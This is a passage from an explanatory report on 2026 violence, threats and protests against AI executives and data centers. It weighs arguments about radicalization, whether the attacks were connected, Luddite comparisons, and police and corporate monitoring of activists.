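The self-defense argument depends on violence being effective, and Yudkowsky argued that it wouldn't be. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, he wrote, the company would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips that company would have used. He argued that researchers are all working on the same problems, so removing one would delay a discovery by a few months at most. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

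He therefore wants an international treaty that puts the specialized chips used for large AI systems under supervision in every country. He compared violence by desperate individuals to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however certain the diagnosis was.

This is a strong argument against the Altman attack in particular, because OpenAI would have found another chief executive and its competitors would have carried on. The argument is weaker against someone who hopes to start a campaign of attacks, which was allegedly the aim of the document police found, because many attacks might frighten researchers into leaving the field. Yudkowsky answered that movements that turn to violence lose public sympathy and usually fail. He appealed to statistics without citing a study, but attacking a family home is a bad way to win support for a treaty.

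Someone can believe that AI threatens human extinction and still refuse to use violence because it is wrong and wouldn't help. Some opponents denied this, saying that anyone who really believed in the danger would use violence, so those who condemned it must be either lying or cowards. Mowshowitz collected several such posts, including one that asked Elmore why she didn't bomb a data center. He also stressed that violence would be immoral even if it worked, which matters because a purely practical objection would fail as soon as someone thought of an attack that might succeed.

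Yudkowsky does support force by governments. In Time magazine in 2023, he wrote that countries enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In a debate with the podcast host Shapira, the AI engineer John Alioto called this violent rhetoric that helped create the moment. Shapira disagreed. Alioto's reading is unfair to the proposal, which is about governments enforcing a treaty after diplomacy fails. Every law ultimately depends on force, and supporting a law doesn't mean asking private citizens to enforce it with violence. But people probably remember the airstrike, and anyone who heard about it secondhand could easily miss the conditions.

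The main groups also forbid violence and said so immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Stop AI says it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism." Reichstadter's remark about bullets makes that claim harder to accept without qualification, though the group says it removed him in 2025 and no one is known to have acted on his words.

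Rules alone may not prevent radicalization. Agustín Covarrubias, who codirects Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, didn't blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he told The Washington Post that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a reason to take extreme action, so preventing radicalization has to be "an active, ongoing effort."

### Research on rhetoric, grievance and mental illness

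In a study described in UC Irvine School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*, people who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks. The actions in question were government policies, such as spending a huge share of the national budget or declaring martial law, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. The study therefore doesn't directly support the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe contributed to the violence.

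Nearly a third of the participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. If that is true of Americans generally, tens of millions of adults believe this and almost none of them attack anyone. Apocalyptic belief alone is therefore a very poor predictor of who will become violent. It could still slightly raise the tiny risk that someone does, and a study of attitudes would not detect that.

Other researchers emphasized grievance. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, the 19th-century English textile workers who smashed machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He thought ignoring people's objections to AI could breed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behavior. On this view, telling critics to be quiet might increase the danger. Researchers in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting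 rapid technological change* warned that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could also push more people toward violence.

But Moreno-Gama had places to talk about his fears, and politicians and executives were discussing extinction publicly, so it is hard to say that nobody had listened. He may well have felt that nobody was acting. Political violence had also become more common in the United States over issues unrelated to AI. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or corporations. AI warnings can't explain that increase, which may have made attacks over any issue more likely.

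Mental illness is a weaker general explanation for terrorism than many people assume. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022), which combined many studies, found no support for it as a general explanation but some evidence of higher rates of mental illness among people who act alone, according to *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*. In one study cited in *Radicalisation in adolescents*, 8% of lone-actor terrorists had schizophrenia, a higher rate than in the general population.

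Moreno-Gama faces no terrorism charge, but he allegedly acted alone for a cause, so these lone actors are the closest comparison. The figure also means 92% of them did not have schizophrenia, and almost no one with schizophrenia attacks anybody. His lawyer's claim that he was psychotic is therefore plausible, but it needs evidence about him specifically. If it is true, the warnings may still have mattered, because people often build delusions from ideas they have come across. An ill man who had never heard of AI extinction might have attacked someone else or no one.

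One case can't show which of these would have happened. To measure the effect of the warnings, researchers would need to compare attacks among otherwise similar people who had and hadn't heard them, and a single alleged attack is far too few for that. Even a full psychiatric evaluation would help explain only his actions, not the general effect of talking about extinction.

### The note in Indianapolis

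None of this explains the Gibson shooting, where the only known message was about data centers. Yet in the passage Slashdot quoted, The Wall Street Journal described people who think they must stop an AI apocalypse "by any means necessary" and gave the shots at Gibson's home as its first example.

The shooter could privately have feared extinction, but Gibson would have been a strange target for someone with that fear, because blocking one modest data center would not have slowed the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky similarly argues that keeping a data center out of a state may hold down electricity prices there for a while but wouldn't stop superintelligence.

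## Were the attacks part of one movement, and did the violence spread?

The two April attacks were probably unconnected, and nobody appears to have attacked the home of another AI executive or data center supporter in the United States by early December. Threats, vandalism and mass arrests followed, some in Canada and Europe, though most of the people arrested had not hurt anyone.

### Were the April attacks connected?

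If the attacks belonged to a connected wave, at least one of these should be true:

- The attackers had organizers or contacts in common.
- One attacker copied the other's methods.
- One attacker named the other, or a source they shared, as an inspiration.
- Attacks like these had become more frequent than the usual rate of political violence would predict.

The attacks have no known common organizer. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (April 30, 2026) found "no demonstrable ties" between them and no claim of membership in any shared organization. Moreno-Gama had posted in the forums of PauseAI and Stop AI, but neither group has any known link to the Gibson shooting. Police have not identified the shooter in that case, though, so nobody can rule out a link.

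The methods also differed. The Indianapolis attack involved gunfire and a three-word note, while the San Francisco attack allegedly involved a firebomb and a long signed document. Both attackers came to a home at night, but a home is an obvious place to find someone who works in a guarded building, so neither needed to get the idea from the other.

Some evidence suggests that an earlier killing, rather than the Gibson shooting in Indianapolis, inspired the Altman attack. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath researcher, stated in *War Against Technology* (2026) that Luigi Mangione's alleged killing of a health insurance executive influenced it. The public evidence for this is mainly the suspect's remark about "Luigi-ing" executives, which is suggestive but weak. The suspect had also probably left Texas before he could have read about the Gibson shooting.

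The hardest question to answer is whether such attacks had become more frequent. Lubrano noted that nobody keeps a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, so April can't be compared with a known usual rate. Two attacks in just over four days could be a coincidence. If four unrelated attacks of this kind happened at random times in a year, there would be about a 13% chance that at least two of them fell that close together.

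### The argument for a wider wave

Lubrano didn't think anyone had coordinated the attacks. He thought attackers with different backgrounds were converging on similar targets, and most of his examples came from Europe. In January, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. An anarchist network called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and listed the electricity used by AI data centers among its reasons. The previous November, an anarchist cell had set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, France. In early April, cells also claimed arson attacks on a research center under construction in Pisa and on electrical facilities near Bourges that supplied arms factories.

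*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) called the Altman attack "another step" in a quiet escalation over recent years. It defined anti-technology extremism as the belief that technology is a single harmful system, a "mega-machine," that people must eradicate.

This describes the European cells well but the American cases poorly. Someone who fears extinction from AI, as Moreno-Gama apparently did, may not object to power stations or phones. The person who wrote "No Data Centers" may have objected to only one building. Lubrano acknowledged that both cases could involve people without ties to any particular ideology. If so, little connects the cases except anger about a technology.

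The evidence of a connection is weaker for the April attacks than for the 2025 attacks on Tesla. According to Lubrano, anarchist blogs circulated a call titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla," and attackers then hit dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin. The attacks shared a slogan, target and method. No similar call is known to have preceded the April attacks.

Lubrano also told Dawn that "lone wolves" was an inaccurate term because such people are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem." That description fits Moreno-Gama, who discussed his fears in several online communities. But many people who never attack anyone do the same, and people who read the same posts aren't necessarily part of a movement.

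Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, proposed a different link between the attacks. In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), he argued that AI creates an "accountability gap": when a computer system contributes to a harmful decision, the people it hurts often can't tell who is responsible, so their anger may turn toward whoever is visible. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reported his further suggestion that as executives hire more guards, attackers may target local officials, who usually have none.

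Altman fits the first part of this theory, since he is the best-known public figure in AI. Gibson fits it less well, because residents knew exactly who had supported the data center and who could have called it down for a separate vote, so there was no gap in accountability. Better security after the Altman attack can't explain the choice of Gibson, because the Gibson shooting came first. Executives may already have been harder to reach after an insurance executive was killed in 2024, but there is no sign that the Indianapolis shooter considered attacking one.

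### The Industrial Revolution and the Luddites

Some experts saw the attacks as a reaction to rapid economic change. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they reminded him of the Second Industrial Revolution in the late 1800s and early 1900s, when many people left farms for long shifts in dangerous factories and came to resent the owners. Tomic thought AI was bringing change faster and on a larger scale while "the institutions are lagging."

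People attacked industrialists in that period too. In 1892, during a steel strike in Pennsylvania, the anarchist Alexander Berkman shot and stabbed Henry Clay Frick, the chairman of Carnegie Steel, who survived. Berkman wasn't one of the strikers, but he hoped the attack would rouse workers. Anarchists called such attacks "propaganda of the deed." Lubrano applied the term to the Altman attack because of the document's reference to leading by example.

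Tomic's comparison could hold even if the attackers were unconnected. He said the person behind the firebombing was "most likely" just a disturbed individual, but he still saw parallels. Rapid change could make many people anxious and slightly raise the chance that one of them turns violent. This explanation is plausible, but two attacks are too few to test it.

Other commentators cited an older precedent, the Luddites, who from 1811 broke textile machines that employers were using to cut wages and replace skilled workers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the Luddites first sought negotiation, regulation and protection. Some turned to machine-breaking only after these efforts failed, which the institute called "collective bargaining by riot." The Spectator wrote that the Luddites opposed exploitation rather than technology, and that they lost. Parliament made machine-breaking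 punishable by death in 1812.

The comparison with the Luddites fits the lawful backlash fairly well. Graduates who booed AI often used it themselves and were angry about what employers might do with it. Residents of Festus and Martindale-Brightwood went to hearings and asked for rules, as the Luddites had at first.

The comparison with the Luddites fits the two attacks poorly. The Luddites acted in groups, signed letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd, and made demands that employers could meet. They mostly attacked machines, although a few murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, in 1812. The Altman attack and the Gibson shooting targeted people's homes, and neither is known to have involved a group.

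The Luddites also had few lawful options, since most English workers couldn't vote and unions were illegal. People who wanted to stop a data center in April 2026 had far better methods than violence. In Indianapolis, the council had not yet voted on the proposed data center when someone shot at Gibson's door. The next day, voters in Festus removed every council member who was up for reelection.

Will Rinehart rejected the comparison in his op-ed *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling* (2026), though he saw "a dark form of anti-technology politics" taking shape. Veilleux-Lepage thought the main difference from earlier reactions to technology was speed, saying in an AlterNet article that people had no time "to build resilience" to the changes. This may be true of jobs, but it explains less about the Gibson shooting, since people have long fought over what gets built near their homes.

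### Threats to local officials

The attacks may instead have been separate acts in a country where political violence was already common. The best figures are for local officials. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) cites data from Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative showing 14% more threats and harassment against them in 2024 than in 2023, and 74% more than in 2022.

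Threats therefore rose by about 53% between 2022 and 2023 and much more slowly the following year. Most of the increase came well before opposition to data centers surged in 2025 and 2026, so data centers can't have caused it. In February 2026, slides from the Bridging Divides Initiative (2026) described a "persistent high baseline since 2022" and a dataset of more than 2,000 incidents.

There was also no visible buildup just before the attacks. Threats and harassment fell between February and March 2026, according to the Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026). The researchers had recorded 15 events for March, most with an unknown or unclassified motive. The drop may not mean much, because 15 is a small number and the researchers may have added late reports afterward.

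These figures make it more plausible that the Gibson shooting was unconnected to a national movement against AI. An official who backed an unpopular landfill might have been at risk too. But most incidents in the dataset are threats or harassment, which are far less serious than 13 shots through a door. Data centers also gave angry people a new reason to confront officials, in hundreds of towns at once. Most likely, hostility toward officials was already high and data centers became another source of it.

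### What happened after April

In the months that followed, people did several very different things that news reports sometimes grouped together as violence.

| Date (2026) | Incident | Danger to people | Property damage | Civil disobedience or rule-breaking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | A township treasurer in Michigan resigns | Death threats | None reported | None reported | Miami Herald |
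| July | Activists throw balloons of chemicals at a Dutch data center | No injuries reported | Unclear | Yes | The Soufan Center |
| By August 4 | Police arrest at least 37 data center protesters in the year so far | Most were peaceful | Not given | Mostly minor rule-breaking | Morales |
| September | Vandals damage two AI offices in Montreal | No injuries reported | Smashed windows, graffiti | None reported | Wilkins |
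| November 6 | Protesters occupy a data center site in Amsterdam | Clashes with police | Damage and suspected theft | 150–200 people held for trespassing | Corder and Naishadham |

Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned at a board meeting over threats tied to a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The Miami Herald reported that one sender hoped board members would die of Lyme disease. That message was vicious but not a plan to hurt anyone. Still, officials can't easily tell which messages are serious, and a month after the Gibson shooting they had more reason to worry.

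For *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), the Soufan Center tried to measure such threats by collecting posts about data centers, mainly from X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026. It found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all posts opposing data centers. Direct threats of violence were mostly about sabotaging infrastructure, and few were aimed at council members or planning commissions. Posts about data centers surged in April and remained more frequent afterward, but threats came in short bursts.

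Some people also cheered the violence. When a Heatmap reporter posted about the Gibson shooting, popular replies included "MOSA - make officials scared again." Such replies could encourage imitators, though no later attacker is publicly known to have cited either April attack.

The Soufan Center also listed an alleged June plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House among its signs of escalation. Prosecutors charged eight men with planning to kill government officials and others there, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*. The connection to data centers is weak. According to a criminal complaint described in NOTUS's *Feds Say Thwarted UFC Attack Involved Snipers and Exploding Drones*, one man's mother listed the group's grievances as corruption, the Epstein files and "data centers taking up all the water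 in communities." If the allegations are true, these men hated the government and would probably have found other reasons to attack it.

On April 15, five days after the Altman attack, a man entered Anthropic's lobby in San Francisco by following an employee through the door. He told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to records seen by The Wall Street Journal. The encounter ended without violence.

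### The arrests at data center meetings

Morales (2026) reported on August 4, in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*, that most of those arrested had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules," so these arrests are poor evidence that the violence spread. In September, Gliha and Freeman (2026) described residents being arrested at public meetings and officials facing threats in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. Both make meetings tense, but refusing to give up the microphone has little in common with threatening to kill a treasurer.

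Thirty-seven arrests in seven months is also a small number compared with how many public meetings were probably held about data centers. More than 600 local governments had recently paused data centers by September, and most would have held at least one public meeting first. The number of arrests also depends on how officials run their meetings. Some councils had stopped taking public comments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. Giving residents fewer chances to speak lawfully could lead to more arrests even if they behave no worse.

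### Montreal and Amsterdam

In mid-September, vandals attacked the Montreal buildings of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and a nearby AI company, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), which drew on reports by the Canadian broadcasters CBC and CTV. A Montreal police spokesperson said about 10 people had smashed windows and sprayed graffiti, including the message "burn the data centers." The word "ransack" in the title is too strong for what police described. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found nearby and released her without conditions.

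This was a group attack on property, so it was closer to what the Luddites did than either April attack was. Mila was an odd target for anyone worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about that risk. The graffiti about data centers suggests that the vandals had other concerns, or didn't distinguish between AI organizations.

The Amsterdam protest in November was much larger. Protesters broke into the construction site of a Microsoft data center, where some climbed a crane and set off flares while others clashed with police, according to *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026). Police said they had detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, slightly exaggerated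 this.

The climate group Fossielvrij NL had planned a demonstration there, while another group, Geef Tegengas, tried to cut through the fence, according to InternetUA's *У Нідерландах затримали до 200 учасників протесту проти будівництва дата-центру Microsoft* (2026), which relayed a report from the German news agency dpa. Police took the tools and offered to let people continue to a designated protest area, but some then forced their way onto the site. Police suspected a few of damaging property or taking things from the site.

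The protesters' reasons were mixed as well. Many were pro-Palestinian activists, and Microsoft had acknowledged selling cloud services and software to the Israeli military (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*). A spokesman for Geef Tegengas mentioned "AI slop", surveillance and war. Microsoft said it respected people's right to protest peacefully but didn't condone unlawful or dangerous acts.

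Unlike the April attacks, this protest was part of an organized movement. Dozens of groups had planned events in 15 European countries over two days to demand a moratorium on large data centers. They coordinated openly, and most of what they planned was lawful. The occupation was mainly civil disobedience, with some property damage and fighting.

### Police monitoring in Philadelphia

The best-documented case of American police watching AI's critics began before the April attacks. In a December 2025 bulletin, the Philadelphia Police Department's Delaware Valley Intelligence Center warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were likely interested in attacking AI data centers. The center is one of the country's "fusion centers," which share intelligence among local, state and federal agencies. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin's contents in The Intercept in June,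 in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

The center knew of no specific plans and had only "medium confidence" that data centers in the region faced threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper could not independently verify the document. The center's evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to the novel *Dune*. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful protest, so the center treated some lawful acts as warning signs.

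The *Dune* references lend some support to both sides. Moreno-Gama's alias also came from the novels, so an analyst following the center's advice might have noticed him. But the novels have sold millions of copies and critics of AI often joke about them, so the analyst would probably also have flagged many people who posed no threat.

Even a very accurate system for identifying future attackers would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 3 of the 360,000 members of Facebook groups opposed to data centers would ever attack someone. If police identified all three and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, they would still flag about 3,600 harmless people. Investigating them all would take officers away from real threats, and people who learned that police were watching might stop going to meetings.

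Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected to associating AI skeptics with terrorists, saying the skeptics had "legitimate, popular political concerns." In June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee went further than the police had and asked the administration to investigate whether China was secretly funding opponents of data centers. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the claim unsubstantiated. Foreign money could have reached some groups, but it would hardly explain the lopsided local votes in November.

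### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

AI companies were also watching for threats. In September, Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists. He relied mainly on a job posting and a podcast in which Anthropic's security staff discussed their work. One manager recalled getting an hour's warning that a protest would start early, which let the staff take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. The job posting asked for someone to track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism."

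Boguslaw called this a "pre-crime" approach, though the staff he quoted used milder terms, such as "proactive and predictive." Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," which it said helped it notice escalation early. That is a reason to track people who seem dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the company lists activism beside terrorism.

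Checking the time of a public protest to avoid it is ordinary security work. Keeping files on lawful activists would be much more troubling, but a job posting doesn't show how far Anthropic does this. Common Dreams' headline, *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), made surveillance of dissenters sound like the system's established purpose.

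In another case, in 2025, Anthropic reported to San Francisco police that a user had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." The company was right to report this, but it refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy, so they could not judge how serious he was. Police did not arrest the man, who later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking.

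Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, because it could face "significant liability" if it ignored a threat and someone got hurt. He also warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel pressure to report people whom police shouldn't be targeting. A false alarm does the company little harm, but the person it reports may find armed officers at the door.

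The case for watching for threats is still strong. The document police took from Moreno-Gama allegedly named other possible targets, and Stop AI had warned police about its own cofounder. A security team that ignored such warnings would be negligent. The best dividing line is probably between people who talk about hurting someone and people who merely oppose AI, even rudely or disruptively.

Lubrano supports better protection for executives, researchers and infrastructure, but warns that treating lawful critics as security threats "only amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions." Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that regulation isn't a concession to extremists and that New York's pause on data centers would help "narrow the accountability gap." A pause might calm people who object to a local data center, but probably not those who fear that AI will cause human extinction.
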